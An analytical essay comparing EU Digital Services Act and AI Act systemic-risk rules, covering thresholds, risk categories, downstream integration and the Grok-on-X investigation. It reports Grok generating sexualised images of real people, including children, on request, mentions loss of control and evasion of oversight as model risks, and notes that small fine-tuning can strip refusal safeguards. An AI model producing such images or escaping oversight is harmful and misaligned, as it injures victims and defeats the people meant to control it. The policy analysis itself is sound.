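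The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. It qualifies as a search engine because it answers questions partly by searching the web, and OpenAI's published user numbers cover only this search function. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports 11.2 million monthly users in October 2024 and an average of 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold. The average rose to about 120 million by September 2025 and 159 million by March 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure, 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

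The designation came eleven months after the end of the first six-month period in which ChatGPT search exceeded the threshold. In the meantime, a Commission spokesman said that large language models could fall under the DSA but needed to be assessed on a "case-by-case basis", GDN Online reported. Even with a numerical threshold, the Commission still has to use judgement if it must first decide what kind of service it is dealing with.

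It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the part that retrieves information but not the part that converses. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate the two functions, and that search users are only a fraction of ChatGPT's users. In their view, the chat function might still fall within OpenAI's risk assessment as a "related system", which Article 34 requires providers to examine.

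The Commission's account gives some support to the wider reading. Business Standard reports that the Commission will have powers to examine the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable". But that phrase doesn't settle what OpenAI must assess when ChatGPT produces a conversational answer without searching the web.

OpenAI does not publish the training computation of its leading models. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, and OpenAI has signed the AI Code. OpenAI therefore almost certainly has duties under both laws. A competitor with an equally capable model but few EU users could have only the AI Act's extra duties, while a popular search engine built on another company's model could have only the DSA's.

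### Where the tests go wrong

Wikipedia was among the first 19 services the Commission designated. It carries no commercial advertising and does not select articles to keep each reader on the site, so it lacks the business model that recital 79 of the DSA associates with harm. It must still assess its systemic risks and undergo an audit, because the DSA has no exemption for low-risk services. However, mitigation measures must be proportionate to the risks found, which limits the consequences of including such a service.

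The DSA can also miss harm concentrated in one country. Every person in Poland could use a service and it would still fall short of the threshold of 45 million users. Amazon complained that platforms limited to one country could create similar risks yet escape the extra duties. On Palumbo's reading, the court considered this irrelevant because only the number of users in the EU matters.

Training computation is an even less direct measure of harm than user numbers. Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act may cover computationally intensive models that few institutions use, while missing smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure. They also note that people have used image models well behind the frontier to create fake sexual images. A specialised model that does not count as general-purpose can fall outside the rules before its training computation is considered.

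ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, poses this problem. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts what is missing. Qureshi and colleagues compared its capabilities with seven steps a person might take to carry out a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon.

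ESM3 probably falls outside the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models because it generates proteins, not human language. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can apply it only to models that already count as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could interpret "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3 under Annex XIII and revise its guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, so changing them would be much easier than amending the Act.

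The computation figures make the gap look even wider. Qureshi and colleagues put the smallest version, which the public can download, at 1.07 × 10^24 operations. But the usual approximation gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for its 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they cite. The published figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version better. If it belongs to that version, the smallest one, which is the hardest to control, would fall below even the 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose model.

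The danger is less certain than the legal gap. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and their own judgement, not on experiments. They acknowledge that other researchers doubt whether current biological tools add much to real-world risk.

Under recital 111, a model's total computation includes work that improves it before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Reinforcement learning after the initial training, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good results, should therefore count. The approximation used for the Llama models does not include it, so a provider that relies on reinforcement learning must add that computation separately.

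The training computation total does not include the computation a model uses to answer questions once it is in service. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts and selects the best. Two models with the same training computation can therefore differ greatly in capability. Hacker and colleagues note that advances in reinforcement learning and efficiency challenged the threshold before the EU had properly put it into practice. The Commission could respond by changing the threshold or designating individual models.

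The standard for high-impact capabilities also changes over time, because it refers to the "most advanced" models. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". When better models appear, an older one may no longer meet the standard, even though its risks and uses have not changed. If progress slows and many models perform equally well, it becomes unclear which count as the most advanced.

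The fixed threshold and the changing definition can lead to different results for the larger Llama model. It was trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of computation, so the presumption continues to apply. But more capable models have been released since 2024, and its provider could now argue that it no longer has high-impact capabilities. Anyone who downloaded the model can still use all its original capabilities.

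A rising standard concentrates supervision on new dangers, and once a capability is widely available, strict duties for one more model that has it may achieve little. These are reasons to limit the number of models the Commission supervises, but they do not show that older models have become safe. The DSA avoids this problem because a platform stays in the top tier as long as it has enough users, however old its technology.

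Hacker and colleagues propose defining systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, then setting separate limits on who has the extra duties. Those limits could be based on training computation, benchmark results, release dates or company size. The legislature would have to amend the AI Act to do this, because the Commission can update the thresholds in Article 51 but not the definitions in Article 3.

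## Deciding which risks to assess

Once a service or model is in the top tier, its provider must decide which harms to look for. Article 34 of the DSA gives very large platforms four categories to assess. The AI Act defines systemic risk but contains no such list, so the drafters of the AI Code wrote one. Signatories must always assess the four risks on that list, and they must also search for others.

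### The two lists

The DSA's categories are broad. Illegal content includes child sexual abuse material and hate speech, and recital 80 extends the category to illegal activities such as the sale of banned products. The fundamental rights category covers the whole EU Charter, although Article 34 names several rights, including privacy, freedom of expression and non-discrimination. Recital 83 mentions addictive design and false health information under health and well-being. The recitals offer much less guidance on civic discourse and elections, which Hacker and colleagues attribute to persistent disagreement among member states about how responsible platforms should be for political speech.

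Disinformation shows how much depends on interpretation. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* points out that Articles 34 and 35 never mention it and that the recitals give it only as an example. Yet the Commission's first guidelines on reducing systemic risk dealt with interference in elections, and the first official DSA code of conduct, in February 2025, was on disinformation. The consensus that it is a systemic risk grew out of years of discussion among politicians, journalists, academics and campaigners. Researchers still disagree about how common disinformation is, whether it changes political behaviour and whether fact-checking helps.

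The AI Code's specified risks are narrower. The Safety and Security chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces in full, describes them roughly as follows:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: the model enables an attack or accident, for example by making a weapon much easier to design or obtain;
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
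- cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software vulnerabilities automatically;
- harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The chapter names many other risks as examples for signatories to consider. The table matches each DSA category with the closest risks in the chapter.

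| DSA category | Closest risks in the AI Code | Always assessed? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Illegal, violent or hateful content | No |
| Fundamental rights | Discrimination; loss of privacy; limits on free expression | No, apart from some forms of manipulation |
| Civic discourse, elections and public security | Harmful manipulation; CBRN; cyber offence | Yes |
| Gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being | Sexual images made without consent; harm to public mental health | No |
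| No close match | Loss of control | Yes |

### Harm from content and harm from capabilities

The DSA's categories mostly concern harm that occurs on a platform or spreads through it. Suppose a faked video of a candidate appears two days before an election. The damage depends largely on how many people watch it, so the platform's provider has to consider how fast its recommender system might spread the video, how many voters might see it, and whether moderators who speak the language would notice it in time.

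The AI Code's specified risks concern what a model makes possible, wherever the harm occurs. For the same election, the model's provider has to consider whether the model would make a manipulation campaign significantly more persuasive or better targeted. For weapons and cyberattacks, the provider must consider whether the model significantly lowers the barriers to an attack or increases its impact, which means comparing what attackers could do with and without the model. A single user could cause a disaster, so a model with few users can still present a serious risk. Loss of control may not involve a malicious user, because the model's own behaviour can cause the harm.

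This contrast has exceptions. Addictive design harms a platform's users whatever content they see, and a model can itself produce hateful or illegal material. Hacker and colleagues observe that harmful manipulation is the specified risk closest to the DSA. Even for this risk, testing a model's persuasiveness does not measure how widely its output will circulate.

### Two routes into the AI Code's assessment

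A signatory has no choice about the four specified risks. For all others, the AI Code sets out a process in three steps:

1. The signatory compiles a list of risks that its model might create and that might be systemic. It starts from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, environmental damage, harm to animals and concentration of power. The signatory must also consider past incidents, near misses, similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office.
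2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Three characteristics are essential, and they are the three parts of the Act's definition: specificity to high-impact capabilities, impact on the Union market and spread through the value chain. Six others add weight, such as whether the harm would be fast or hard to reverse. The Code also lists 37 possible sources of risk, from a model's ability to evade human oversight to its number of users.
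3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.

A risk that passes the third step is treated nearly the same as a specified one. The main difference is that the signatory may replace the capability tiers with other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, which it may not do for a specified risk.

A risk that fails the third step drops out of the assessment, so that step is the most important in the process. The Code gives the least guidance on it, because the three essential characteristics merely repeat the Act.

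Signatories may well concentrate on the most extreme dangers. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, is a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code. It describes the developer's aim as addressing "potential catastrophic risks".

### What "specific to" means

Whether a risk counts as systemic depends largely on the requirement that it be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues give three readings of this phrase.

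On one reading, a whole category of risk must be specific to the most advanced models to count as systemic. Cyberattacks and disinformation would not qualify, because older models can also help with them. This reading fits the Act poorly because it would exclude so much, including at least one of the AI Code's own specified risks.

On another reading, a risk is specific to advanced models if the combined probability and severity of the harm are significantly higher for them than for less advanced models. If an older model might give someone who wants to make a biological weapon a little help, and a newer model might give much more, the newer model's risk would be systemic even though the older model posed the same kind of risk. Recital 110 supports this reading because it describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities.

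On this reading, however, a risk is not systemic just because it is high. Suppose an old model and a new one both make unfair recommendations in 5% of hiring decisions, and employers use them equally. The risk from the new model would not be systemic, no matter how many applicants it affected, because the new model is no worse than the old one.

On the broadest reading, the risk only has to arise from capabilities that advanced models have, even if older models have them too. Writing text and generating images would count as such capabilities, so discrimination and false information could both be systemic risks.

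Hacker and colleagues would prefer an approach this open, but conclude that the comparison of risk levels prevails. Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training computation, which would be odd if the term included ordinary text generation. They add that the Commission's guidelines treat these capabilities as specific to the most advanced models. They also rely on the AI Code's list of capabilities, which they consider narrow. The argument from Article 51 is strong enough without the list, which is weaker evidence because it includes tool use and processing several kinds of media, and because a voluntary code cannot settle what the Act means.

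The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter took a similar view. In a statement published with it, they said the core of the definition of systemic risk is its link to the most advanced capabilities. They urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

The definition also requires a significant impact on the Union market. Hacker and colleagues argue for reading this broadly, because they worry that a purely commercial reading would leave out harm to people's dignity or to democracy. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, is less concerned. He expects little practical difference from the DSA, which refers to risks "in the Union", because both laws rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. He adds that the words "society as a whole"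 make the AI Act's definition almost as open-ended as the DSA's list. He is persuasive about the market, but gives little weight to the words "specific to", which have no counterpart in the DSA.

### Large-scale discrimination under both laws

Suppose a model consistently ranks women below equally qualified men for technical jobs, and a very large platform uses it to decide who sees job advertisements. Article 34 of the DSA names non-discrimination, so the platform's provider must assess the risk. This duty applies however advanced the model is and, after the Amazon judgment, whether or not the harm could spread to other companies. The provider must examine how its advertising and recommender systems contribute to the risk and adopt reasonable and proportionate measures against it.

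The model's provider has more to decide. If it has signed the AI Code, it should include discrimination in its initial list of risks, because the Code includes non-discrimination among its examples and "discriminatory bias" among the sources of risk. It must then apply the three parts of the Act's definition of systemic risk.

Two of them are fairly easy to meet. As Hacker and colleagues argue, biased hiring prevents employers from finding the best workers, and biased credit scoring restricts some groups' access to capital, so bias harms the market too. The bias can also spread through the value chain, since many companies may build hiring or lending tools on the same model.

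It is harder to show that discrimination is specific to advanced capabilities. Hacker and colleagues describe mixed evidence. Training larger models with human or AI feedback can reduce some explicit biases, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. One large comparison found that bias depends heavily on the model and the context.

They nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk. They reason that companies use advanced models for more purposes and people trust them more, so the same bias can harm more people. This is the weakest step in their argument, because it relies mainly on how widely people use a model, whereas the definition requires a link to what the model can do. They could reply that people use advanced models widely because the models are so capable. A provider could reasonably take either side, but it would have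 much less work to do if it decided that large-scale discrimination is not a systemic risk.

If the provider decides that the risk is not systemic, the safety chapter does not require it to test the model for discrimination. Anti-discrimination law still applies to employers that use the model. The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to hiring tools built on it, but not before December 2027.

The AI Code includes fundamental rights among its types of risk but barely mentions them in the four specified risks. Hacker and colleagues call this the "fundamental rights gap". An earlier draft listed discrimination as a risk, according to Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI*. A later draft left risks to fundamental rights "for potential consideration". The final text is firmer, since signatories "will draw upon" the examples when compiling their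 lists of risks, but it does not restore discrimination to the risks they must always assess.

False information is even harder to fit into the Act's definition. Hacker and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-3.5 gave false information 40% of the time and GPT-4 29%. If newer models make fewer errors, the risk is not obviously specific to them, although their errors may be more convincing. Under the DSA, a platform that adds such a model to its service must consider false information about elections even if error rates are falling.

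These examples support the claim by Hacker and colleagues that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The DSA does not require a risk to be specific to the most advanced technology or to affect the market, so it captures more of the relevant harms. But it does so only where a very large platform is involved, and its breadth is also the main reason critics call it vague.

### The case for a short list

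The AI Code explains its choice of specified risks only briefly, citing its wider risk categories and "international approaches". But a short list has practical advantages. Developers already had tests for several of the specified risks, such as whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Tests for bias exist too, but people disagree about what counts as fair. Fairness might mean that a model recommends men and women at equal rates, or that it makes equally few mistakes about each, and a model often cannot do both.

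The specified risks also include harms that could kill many people or be irreversible. A provider that had to examine dozens of risks in equal depth might examine all of them badly. The AI Office also has limited resources. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and still wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

A longer list could also duplicate work under the DSA. Very large platforms already assess illegal content and effects on elections, and recital 118 of the AI Act largely accepts that work for models built into their services. Palumbo reads the recital as recognising that the same measures can address overlapping risks. Hacker and colleagues object that separate assessments can miss risks from combining a model with a platform, as when Grok produced sexual images and X spread them. The duplication argument also does not apply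 to models that reach people outside very large platforms.

These are good reasons to demand more rigorous tests for the four specified risks, but weaker reasons to leave it unclear whether providers must assess discrimination at all.

### Objections to vague duties

Some critics fear that vague risk duties will restrict speech. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024), in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, note that governments often cite safety, public security and public health when they suppress speech, and that both laws protect these interests. They consider the phrase "society as a whole" especially open to abuse, because the Commission, which enforces both laws, is a political body. They cite a Politico report that Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, wanted investigations into how X was handling the war between Israel and Hamas. The Commission opened DSA proceedings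 within weeks.

Hacker and colleagues note Palumbo's constitutional concern that the laws may hand over too much political discretion. The argument relies on *Meroni v High Authority*, a 1958 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice limited the powers that public authorities can delegate to private bodies. An authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers that courts can review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to weigh conflicting interests, because that is a political choice. In a later case on the surveillance of sea borders, the court held that rules allowing serious interference with fundamental rights require the legislature to be involved.

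Applied to the DSA, the argument is that a platform decides what healthy public debate requires and then restricts lawful posts to protect it. The DSA's defenders can reply that the legislature itself imposed the duty and required proportionate measures. But a platform might label a false post, demote it or leave it alone, and defend any of these choices as proportionate.

The Court of Justice does not appear to have applied these limits to companies' risk management. *Meroni* may not fit well here, because it concerned bodies that exercised public powers, whereas platforms were moderating their own services long before the DSA. The argument is strongest where the Commission presses a company to restrict lawful speech.

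*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the AI Act makes uncertainty itself a legal category. The legislature did not know what harm general-purpose models would cause, and in his view "systemic risk" stands in for that missing knowledge. The moving standard for high-impact capabilities adds to the uncertainty. More detailed rules also carry a danger, which Carey illustrates with EU fishing law. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, but scientists later asked whether catching the larger ones was harming the stock.

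Carey also objects that the Act leaves model developers to define the risks they must manage. As the leading experts on their own models, they may limit the assessment to what they can measure. According to Chair AI Regulation's summary of a paper by the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis, the Act's definition of systemic risk uses unclear and repetitive terms, such as "high-impact" and "significant impact", which providers might exploit. A provider could argue that a risk is significant but not "systemic", or that it fits none of the Code's categories.

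### How far the objections apply to the AI Code

The AI Code answers much of this criticism for the four specified risks. A signatory cannot use the ambiguity of the Act's definition to avoid assessing them. Carey's objection to companies defining their own risks is also weaker here, because he was writing about drafts, and independent experts appointed by the Commission chose the final list, although companies took part in the consultation. The *Meroni* argument is weak too, because hardly anyone disputes that preventing biological attacks is desirable, and a court can review measurable tiers.

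Signatories still decide how much help to an attacker is "significant" and how much risk is acceptable. The list of risks may also become outdated. The chairs suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

The older objections still apply to harmful manipulation. People disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, especially in politics. If a provider trains its model to refuse persuasive writing about a war, it may prevent some propaganda, but the model will also refuse people with lawful opinions. The Code limits this danger by covering only "strategic distortion" aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, which should exclude most ordinary requests.

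For all other risks, the criticism that the rules are vague applies almost fully, and in one respect it is stronger than under the DSA. A very large platform can dispute how serious discrimination is on its service, but it cannot deny that Article 34 covers it. A signatory of the Code can decide that the same risk is not systemic and assess it no further, much as Karathanasis feared. Under the Code, signatories should interpret its risk lists in good faith, and the Code recognises the precautionary principle where evidence is incomplete, but neither provision settles whether discrimination meets the definition of systemic risk.

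This vagueness could lead providers to assess too many risks or too few. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata fear that providers will treat lawful speech as a risk, while Hacker and colleagues fear that providers will ignore threats to people's rights. Assessing too few seems more likely in ordinary times, because each additional assessment costs money and might delay a release. Political pressure after a scandal could lead providers to assess too many.

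The AI Office could reduce the uncertainty without changing the law. Signatories must take account of relevant information from the Office when they compile their lists of risks, and the Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that, according to the European Commission, promotes consistent application of the Code. The Office could use either channel to explain when discrimination or false information counts as a systemic risk. This would help less with companies that have not signed the Code, because they have only the Act's definition to work from, even for the four specified risks.

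## Assessing harm that arises in other companies' products

The provider of a very large platform runs the service on which most of the harm it must assess occurs. If a faked video of a candidate spreads before an election, the provider can count the views, trace the accounts that shared it and see how often the recommender system promoted it. It can also demote the video and measure the effect. Its logs record nearly everything that happened on the service, though not whether anyone voted differently.

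A model provider is often further from the harm, because other companies may build its model into customer service tools, medical software or programming assistants and run those products themselves. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. They argue that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone connects a model to particular tools in a particular setting. Downstream providers know the setting better but usually have less expertise and know less about the model. Article 55 of the AI Act nevertheless requires the model's provider to assess systemic risks from the model's use as well as its development.

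### What information comes back to the provider

Under the AI Code, signatories must develop scenarios for each systemic risk and model how the harm could come about. In a cyberattack scenario, for example, a criminal might gain access to the model, use it to find a flaw in a hospital's software, and cause the hospital to lose its patient records. Signatories must also gather information from outside their own tests, for example from incident databases, market analyses and interviews with experts. From these sources they can learn how people have misused similar models, but little about products that nobody has built yet. Downstream providers have no duty to contribute to the scenarios.

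The tests depend on assumptions about how others will integrate the model. Signatories should take account of the software around the model as far as they can foresee it, and test the model with the tools it is likely to have in use. They base these expectations on integrations they are planning or considering, and on those they know of for similar models. These integrations may not include anything like an unusual product. Suppose a signatory tests its model as a programming assistant, and a downstream provider then connects it to a company's email and payment accounts. The signatory will learn little about the risks of that product from its test results, and may never find out that the product exists.

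Documentation under Article 53 travels in the opposite direction, from the model provider to downstream providers. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, including:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can be part of;
- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software;
- the technical means needed to integrate it;
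- the type and origin of the training data.

The list does not include the results of safety evaluations, which belong in the separate documentation for the AI Office. But signatories of the AI Code's transparency chapter should normally answer downstream providers' requests for more information within 14 days.

The Act also requires an AI system's original provider to cooperate with a company that changes the system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. That company counts as the system's new provider. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the July 2026 amendments specify that this cooperation includes supplying technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses. As under Article 53, the information goes downstream, and the recipient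 doesn't have to tell the model provider what it has built or what has gone wrong, although the model provider can demand this in its contracts.

Post-market monitoring, which tracks how a model behaves and is used after release, is supposed to correct assumptions made beforehand. A signatory that offers its own products must monitor the model inside them. To monitor use elsewhere, the AI Code suggests collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and searching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of the model's use. Signatories can use these methods to find public complaints and widely shared tricks for bypassing safeguards, but they are much less likely to find misuse inside a private company's software or a hiring tool that ranks women too low.

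Serious incident reports have a similar limit. Under the AI Code, signatories must review police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and help downstream providers and users report incidents to the signatories or to the authorities. The reporting deadlines run from when the signatory learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. Providers of high-risk AI systems will also have to report serious incidents once the postponed rules apply, but to national authorities, not to the company that supplied the model. Gradual harm may never be reported as an incident, because a single rejected job application, for example, does not look serious enough.

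Despite these gaps, the duty should not simply shift to downstream providers, even though they are closer to the harm. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that American software companies have passed risk management on to users who had little control over the software. They also note that some safeguards, such as preventing a model from revealing sensitive training data, work better in the model itself, because otherwise every downstream provider would have to build its own version. The model provider therefore needs to assess what it can before release and revise its assessment as information arrives from people who use the model.

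### The same misuse through three channels

How much information reaches the provider depends on how it distributes the model. Suppose a criminal asks a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write code to exploit it. The criminal might use the provider's own chatbot, another company's programming product that sends requests to the model through the provider's interface (an API), or a copy of the model downloaded to a private computer. Downloading a copy is possible only if the provider has released the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it.

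| What the provider can observe | Its own chatbot | Another company's product, through the interface | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person asking | Account and payment details, which may be false | The customer company's account; the end user only if that company passes on an identifier | Nothing |
| The request and answer | Yes, while it keeps the logs | Usually, unless a contract prevents it from keeping them or a cloud company holds them | Nothing |
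| The product around the model | All of it | Only the instructions and data that pass through the model | Nothing |
| Attempts that safeguards block | Yes | Those its own safeguards block, but not those the customer's software blocks | Nothing |
| The attack on the hospital | Only from the victim, police, press or other outsiders | The same | The same, if anyone can tell which model the criminal used |

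Even with its own chatbot, the provider sees only the request, and a security tester employed by the hospital might type exactly the same words as an attacker. The provider can look for a pattern across the account's conversations, but a careful criminal could split the work among several accounts or use different companies' models for different steps.

The criminal's requests reach the provider through the interface, mixed with those of the customer's other users. If the customer sells security software, requests to find flaws are normal, and the provider may have to ask the customer which user sent them. The provider can cut off the customer's access, but the product would then stop working for everyone else too.

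Once people have downloaded the weights, the provider can count downloads from its own site and read what users publish, but it receives no logs of how they use the model. It cannot block a criminal from using the model or recall the copies. The provider therefore has to do most of its assessment before release. It should test what the model can do after an attacker has removed its safeguards, because it cannot restore them in copies already downloaded.

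Under the DSA, a platform's provider can often watch a risk develop and change the service in response. A model provider comes closest to being able to do this with its own chatbot. Article 55 of the AI Act imposes the same four duties for all three channels, so two signatories could follow the same procedure and produce risk estimates of very different quality.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

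Downstream companies often train a model further on their own data (fine-tuning). Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that changes a model significantly becomes the provider of the modified model. The indicator of a significant change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation its training took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The new provider needs to document only the modification, but if the modified model is a systemic-risk model, the duties of Article 55 also apply.

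The limit is very high for large models. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so a company could add up to about 1.3 × 10^25 without reaching it. That is more than the total at which the Act presumes a new model has high-impact capabilities.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning on small amounts of data can undo much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning the same Llama model on 10 million tokens would take about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^7 ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 operations, roughly 500,000 times less than the guideline's limit. A company that removed safeguards this way and published the modified model would probably not become a provider under the computation test, although the model could be much more dangerous than the original. Connecting a model to new tools requires no training,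 so it does not count towards the limit.

The guideline is sensibly meant to spare the thousands of companies that fine-tune models for harmless reasons from a systemic risk assessment that few of them could carry out. The guideline is only an indicator, so the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. Until the Commission does so, the original provider remains responsible. It can assess in advance how easily others could remove the safeguards, but it cannot examine every modified copy.

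Other rules can still apply to the finished product. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, whichever model those systems use. The Commission sent requests for information under the DSA to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta on the same day, asking how they had assessed and reduced the risk of spreading such apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. An app store can see which apps people download, while the provider of an open model inside one may not know that the app exists. In this case, the DSA can make up for part of what the model provider cannot see, as long as the app reaches its users through a very large platform.

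### Grok on X

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, bought the social network X in March 2025, putting the model's provider and the platform under common ownership. According to EUbusiness, X had been using Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to users' posts. *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) describes two ways to use Grok on X: a private chat, and a public account that replies when tagged in a post.

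In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. When Grok's public account replied with an image, it created and published the image in one step. Euronews (2026) reported that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of women and girls within weeks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

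On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal DSA investigation into X over Grok. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) states that the investigation will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. It will also examine whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before launching functions with a critical impact on its risks, as Article 34 requires. At the same time, the Commission extended an older investigation of X's recommender system. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the older investigation now covers X's switch to a recommender based on Grok.

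In early December 2026, Vergnolle still described the outcome of the Grok investigation as undecided. The Commission has fined X €120 million under the DSA, but for breaches that predate the investigation.

Access to data does not ensure that a company will assess a risk. X and xAI did not face the same barriers as a provider whose model runs in another company's software, because their group could combine the requests people sent to Grok with data on how the images spread. Yet Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. On children's safety, the reports mostly discussed age checks and children's access to X, which would not protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads.

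X could argue that Grok is a separate service. Article 34 covers the platform and its "related systems", which the DSA does not define. Yaşar thinks Grok probably qualifies, because recital 84 tells providers to consider all algorithmic systems that may contribute to the risks, and because Grok is closely integrated into X. If it does, X would have to consider safeguards in the model and chatbot as well as on the platform. Yaşar acknowledges some doubt, since the legislature designed the DSA mainly for user-generated content. Vergnolle examines the legal and technical links between the services and concludes, more confidently, that Grok is either part of X or a related system. Her reading fits the purpose of Article 34 better, because otherwise a platform could avoid assessing a risky feature by assigning it to a sister company.

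### Recital 118 and the case for a joint assessment

If Grok does fall within X's assessment, the presumption in Recital 118 of the AI Act would let X's compliance with the DSA's risk management rules count for xAI too, unless significant systemic risks outside the DSA "emerge and are identified" in the model. A recital can guide how courts interpret Article 55 but cannot override it.

The presumption makes sense only if the platform has examined the model. X's reports did not mention Grok, so applying the presumption to Grok would credit xAI with an assessment that nobody had made. The exception might not help, because a company that does not look for a risk is unlikely to identify it. The presumption also covers only the model's use inside the platform, while xAI also offers Grok through its own website and app.

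The DSA covers some risks better than others. It clearly covers sexual images that spread on X, whereas under the AI Code xAI could decide that this risk is not systemic. For weapons and loss of control, the model's own capabilities matter more than how the platform distributes its output. Karathanasis (2025), in a paper summarised in *AI Act and DSA*, similarly argues that the DSA does not fully address the risks of models that pursue unintended goals or enable dangerous activities, so the AI Act's duties should still apply to them.

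Hacker and colleagues think the presumption can work only if companies assess the model and the platform together. They propose a three-part "reciprocal risk analysis". The platform's assessment would cover how adding AI changes its existing risks, and the model's assessment would cover what happens when the platform distributes its output. The third part would cover risks that neither assessment would reveal alone. For Microsoft's search engine Bing, the analysis would examine both how often the model makes mistakes and how conversational answers change the way people find information.

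A test of the Grok model alone might show that it sometimes agrees to undress a person in a photograph. An assessment of X alone might estimate how quickly illegal images spread and how soon moderators remove them. A joint assessment would also have to cover what happens when anyone can request such an image underneath the victim's own post and Grok answers in public. X could respond by making those replies private or disabling image editing in replies, even before xAI retrained the model.

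The objection is that this doubles the burden. Karathanasis argues that vague terms in both laws already lead companies to carry out exhaustive and costly assessments that do more to prove compliance than to prevent harm, and that smaller companies suffer most. He recommends combining procedures where possible, so that companies report the same information only once.

His concern about smaller companies applies less here, since few of them run a very large platform or train a systemic-risk model. Duplication burdens the companies that do both, but a joint assessment could reduce it. X and xAI could describe Grok's functions, tests and safeguards once and use that material under both laws, adding separate analysis only where the legal duties differ. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that, under the amended AI Act, the AI Office also supervises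 AI systems inside very large platforms and most systems whose model comes from the same corporate group. The companies could therefore deal largely with one authority.

A joint assessment would be harder for a platform that uses another company's model. The platform would need test results that Article 53 does not entitle it to, and the model provider would need user data that the platform may be unwilling or legally unable to share. Neither law requires the two companies to assess the risks jointly, so they would have to agree by contract what to exchange and who must act on the results. A small model provider may have little power to demand data from a very large platform.

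## Deciding when to assess

A risk assessment describes a service or model at one point in time, but providers keep changing both. The DSA deals with this mainly through a yearly deadline. The AI Act and the AI Code instead tie assessment to a model's development and release, so the timing of assessments depends heavily on what counts as a release.

### The calendar for platforms

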